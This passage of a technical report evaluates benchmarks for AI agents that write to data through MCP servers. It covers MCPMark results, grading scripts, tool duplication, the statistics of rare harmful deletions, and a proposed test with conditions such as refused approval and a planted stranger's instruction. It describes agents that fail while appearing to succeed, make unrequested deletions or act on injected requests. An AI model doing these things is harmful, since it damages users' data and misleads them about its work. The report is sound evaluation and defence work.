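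The script runs before the reset, so it can check the agent's changes while they still exist. In one task, the agent must extract contact details from a set of files and write them to a table. Gemini 2.5 Pro created the output files but put the wrong content in them, so the run failed the script's check.

The scripts may not detect unrelated changes. Wu and colleagues describe them as checking whether the final environment satisfies the task's requirements, which corresponds to `change_ok` unless a script also includes a check like `state_ok`. The scripts average about 210 lines, so there is room for such checks. The experts who wrote them also altered the final state by hand to test whether each script distinguished success from failure. Deleting one unrelated record during those tests would quickly show whether a script detects unintended changes.

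Each model had four attempts at every task. These were the results for GPT-5 at medium effort, the best model in the test, and for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Model and tasks | Average success on one attempt | Passed at least once in four | Passed all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all 127 tasks | 52.56% | 68.50% | 33.86% |
| GPT-5, 21 PostgreSQL tasks | 76.19% | 100% | 47.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, all 127 tasks | 28.15% | 44.88% | 12.60% |

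If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, GPT-5 would have passed all four times on 0.5256⁴ = 7.6% of tasks. It actually did so on 43 of the 127 tasks, or 34%, because the tasks differ in difficulty. It passed another 44 some of the time and 40 never.

The middle group matters most for writes. GPT-5 passed each of the 21 PostgreSQL tasks at least once in four attempts, but it passed only 10 of them all four times. The benchmark restores the database before each attempt. A company's agent usually makes its first attempt on the real database, and a second attempt starts from whatever the first left behind.

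Most failures would also have looked like successes to a user. In more than 80% of the failed runs of GPT-5 at high effort, the agent finished normally and only the script showed that the result was wrong. The others ended in a visible problem, such as running out of turns.

*MCPMark* (2026), the version published at a machine-learning conference, reports the same best score of 52.56%. The models in these results all date from 2025, and current models would very probably do much better. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 59.5%, almost 29 points below today's leader. The gap between passing once and passing every time should narrow as scores rise, but measuring how much it narrows requires repeated attempts.

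### What other tests cover

Three more benchmarks run agents on real MCP servers. MCP-Universe has 231 tasks and grades them with programs, some of which fetch the current correct answer. Toolathlon has 108 tasks and checks live software with scripts. LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks on 70 servers, more servers than any of the others, and uses a model to judge each run as a whole. Bandi and colleagues object that such a judge may favour a long answer over a short correct one.

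This table compares these benchmarks with two narrower experiments from earlier in the report. A dash marks a feature that neither Bandi and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues mention when they describe the benchmark.

| Test | Writes included | What decides a pass | Unrequested changes scored | Lost replies simulated | Approval tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | no | the final answer | no | no | no |
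| MCPMark | yes | a script that checks the final state | depends on the script | – | no |
| Toolathlon | – | a script that checks live software | – | – | – |
| MCP-Universe | some; mostly reads | a program | – | – | – |
| LiveMCPBench | yes | a model's overall judgement | – | – | – |
| Li's retry experiments | yes | a hidden ledger of effects | duplicates | yes | no |
| Yao and colleagues' notes server | yes | whether a planted deletion succeeds | that one deletion | no | yes |

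The large benchmarks measure whether an agent can do the task, while the narrow experiments each measure one way a write can go wrong. MCP Security Bench is a third kind of test, in which every run contains an attack. A model's results on these tests are hard to combine. An agent could score highly on MCPMark, handle lost replies well in Li's simulated services and still delete the March list in an ordinary run, because neither test requires it to leave the list alone.

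Approval is hard to include in benchmarks such as MCP-Atlas and MCPMark because they send one request and let the agent work until it answers, with nobody present to ask. Wu and colleagues suggest adding ambiguous tasks in which the agent would have to ask a clarifying question. These tasks would need a simulated user, who could also refuse permission.

### Benchmark tools and deployed tools

A benchmark can also mislead if its tools differ from the ones people connect. Afsar compared the descriptions of the 2,766 tools from the random sample of local servers with those in BFCL v4 and UltraTool, two benchmarks that test whether a model picks the right function and fills in its arguments.

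Much of the test material turned out to be repetition. Afsar counted a tool as an exact duplicate if its name and description both matched an earlier one:

| Collection | Tool records | Exact duplicates | Distinct tools | Near-duplicates among distinct tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed MCP servers | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2,756 | 2.8% |
| BFCL v4 | 8,726 | 68.8% | 2,724 | 16.7% |
| UltraTool | 14,084 | 85.6% | 2,032 | 0.3% |

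A benchmark can reasonably set 20 different tasks for the same calendar, so repeating a tool isn't a mistake in itself. But counting each of BFCL's 8,726 records as a different tool would overestimate the benchmark's variety by a factor of three.

To find near-duplicates, Afsar removed exact copies and scored the similarity of each pair of tools from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same wording), giving more weight to rare words. The last column counts tools with at least one partner at 0.70 or above. Among deployed tools, both tools in every such pair came from the same server, where one author had written a family of similar descriptions. In BFCL, nearly all the near-duplicates were in separate tasks.

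The contrast between BFCL and the MCP servers is weaker than it looks. With exact copies removed, BFCL had only 1.8 tools per task, compared with 14.2 per MCP server, so two similar tools had few chances to appear in the same task. The count also omits seven of BFCL's 20 files, including those with longer conversations, because those files store their tool definitions elsewhere. UltraTool has fewer near-duplicates than the deployed servers, so BFCL's repetition does not extend to artificial test collections in general.

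The method compares tools by the wording of their descriptions rather than by what they do. Tang and colleagues' 18 tools for sending email through Gmail would count as unrelated if their descriptions were worded differently, even though they do the same job. Different wording also makes the task harder for an agent, which has to recognise that two tools from different authors would send the same message. A benchmark in which similar tools have nearly identical descriptions gives the agent little practice at this.

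Afsar did not compare how many tools in each collection can write or delete. That comparison would show whether a benchmark's tools are as dangerous as deployed tools, but it would require reading the tools' code or running them, because most of the deployed tools in the sample have no annotations.

### Why writes are expensive to test

Reading doesn't change the test data, so hundreds of agents can share one copy. After a write, the test program has to restore the data before the next run. It can easily replace a folder or a local database with a saved copy, but for a remote service such as Notion, it may have to rebuild the pages through the same interface the agent used. Agents that run at the same time on such a service also each need their own area.

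Testing an agent on live accounts puts people outside the test at risk. If the agent picks the wrong channel or customer, it could post to real colleagues or issue a real refund. MCPMark's instructions for writing browser tasks recommend using a test copy of a website for this reason. The copy has to behave like the original, including its errors and delays.

Effects can also occur outside what the checking script covers. Uploading code to GitHub may start an automatic build, which may publish the result or notify somebody. If the script checks the repository as soon as the agent stops, it may finish before the build does.

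Bandi and colleagues criticise benchmarks that use simulated servers because the results may not predict performance on real ones. However, simulation has a large advantage for testing writes, because a simulated server can record every effect and deliberately drop a reply. Li's experiments depended on both. Running real software in a private container is a good compromise where the software permits it, as a database does, because the tester can record each change as it happens.

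Bandi and colleagues also argue that the work of writing a checking script for every task has kept other benchmarks below 250 tasks. The reported hours only partly support this. Each MCPMark task took three to five hours of expert work, including its script, while read-only MCP-Atlas tasks took 4.6 hours on average. At those rates, MCPMark's tasks took roughly 380 to 640 hours in total and MCP-Atlas's about 4,600. The comparison is imprecise because MCPMark's experts had help from AI agents, but the difference in size seems to be due more to the hours available than to the work each script required.

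### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks that involve writes, under a check that would catch any harmful deletion, and there are none. Let *p* be the true share of tasks in which the agent makes one. If the *n* tasks are independent, the calculation used earlier for partly annotated servers gives the highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result:

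(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With *n* = 1,000, *p* is 0.299%. If a company's agents perform 10,000 such tasks a day, the test would not rule out about 30 harmful deletions a day at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Tasks without a harmful deletion | Highest rate not ruled out | Harmful deletions at 10,000 tasks a day |
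|---|---|---|
| 127 | 2.3% | 233 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 1 every ten days |

The top row uses the number of tasks in MCPMark. The rates shown are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. But a test can easily miss a rate high enough to matter. If the agent makes one harmful deletion in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding none, and the company still loses a record a day on average. One harmful deletion among the 1,000 tasks would raise the upper limit to about 0.47%.

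Writing 30,000 separate tasks at three to five hours each would take 90,000 to 150,000 hours, or 45 to 75 years of work for one person. Running existing tasks repeatedly is much cheaper. At GPT-5's 2025 cost of about one dollar per MCPMark task, 30,000 runs would have cost about 30,000 dollars.

Repeated runs provide less information than new tasks, however, because they are not independent. Some accidents depend mainly on the situation, like the clean-up that followed a wrong database address in a settings file. In the extreme case, a task either always leads to a harmful deletion or never does. Thirty clean runs of each of 1,000 tasks would then provide no more information than one run of each, and the upper limit would still be 0.3%. Near-identical tasks have the same effect, so the repetition Afsar found matters for safety claims as well as for counting tools.

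Testers need fewer trials if they create the dangerous situation deliberately. Suppose the reply to one payment in 100 is lost. If an agent handles 1,000 lost replies without a duplicate, its duplicate rate in that situation is probably below 0.3%, so lost replies probably cause duplicates in fewer than 0.3% × 1% = 0.003% of all payments. Reaching the same limit with ordinary payments would take about 100,000 of them. The tester has to know how often replies are lost in practice, which a company can get from its own logs, and the result covers only duplicates caused by lost replies.

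### A test that would cover the gaps

A better benchmark could start with 100 tasks of the MCPMark kind and run each of them under several conditions. The data should contain tempting mistakes, such as two customers named Meyer, a test database whose name resembles the live one and an old note that looks disposable. The test program would produce the conditions automatically:

| Condition | What the test program does | What the agent should do |
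|---|---|---|
| ordinary | nothing unusual | make the requested change and no other |
| lost reply | makes the change but drops the reply | make sure the change happens only once |
| delayed request | reports a timeout and makes the change later | avoid a duplicate, or report that the outcome is unknown |
| changed record | edits the record after the agent has read it | keep the other edit, or stop and report it |
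| refused approval | has a simulated user refuse the call | leave the data alone and not try another tool |
| no way to ask | uses a host that cannot relay a server's question | make no destructive change |
| planted instruction | puts a stranger's request in a record | ignore it |

These conditions cover only some of the eight anomalies that Trofimov and Novikov describe. Testing for a phantom compensation, for example, would need a simulated supplier that reacts to an order before the agent withdraws it.

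The simulated services would record every effect, including messages, in a ledger that the agent could not access. They would store the messages without delivering them. At the end of a run, the test program would wait for scheduled jobs and delayed requests to finish. It would then compare the complete data with the starting copy and check the ledger for effects that the agent had reversed or sent elsewhere.

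Each run should get three separate results: whether the agent completed the task, whether it caused any unwanted effect, and whether it reported accurately to the user. If these were averaged, a run with an unwanted deletion could still score well because the agent gave a good answer. Publishing only the second result would be just as misleading, because an agent that refuses every request never deletes anything. When the correct behaviour is to stop, as after a refused approval, stopping should count as completing the task.

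Before using a grading script, its author should test it on final states with known faults, such as one missing record, one duplicate payment and one extra email, and confirm that it rejects each of them. It should also accept several correct results that differ in harmless ways.

Running each of the 100 tasks ten times under each of the seven conditions would take 7,000 runs, or 1,000 per condition. At MCPMark's rates, writing the tasks would take 300 to 500 hours and running them would cost about 7,000 dollars, not counting the work of building the services. If all 1,000 runs in a condition were clean and independent, the upper limit would be 0.3%. If the outcome depended entirely on the task, there would be only 100 independent results, and the limit would be about 3%. The benchmark's publisher should therefore report both the number of tasks and the number of runs. Half of the tasks could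 stay private, as with MCP-Atlas, so that developers cannot train their models on them.

The results would apply to the particular combination of model, host and servers tested. MCP-Atlas and MCPMark use much the same plain client for every model because they set out to compare models. The "refused approval" condition requires a host that shows the approval request, and many hosts don't do so by default. A company would learn more from running the 100 tasks on the host its employees use, with the same approval settings and copies of the same servers, than from a published score for the model alone.
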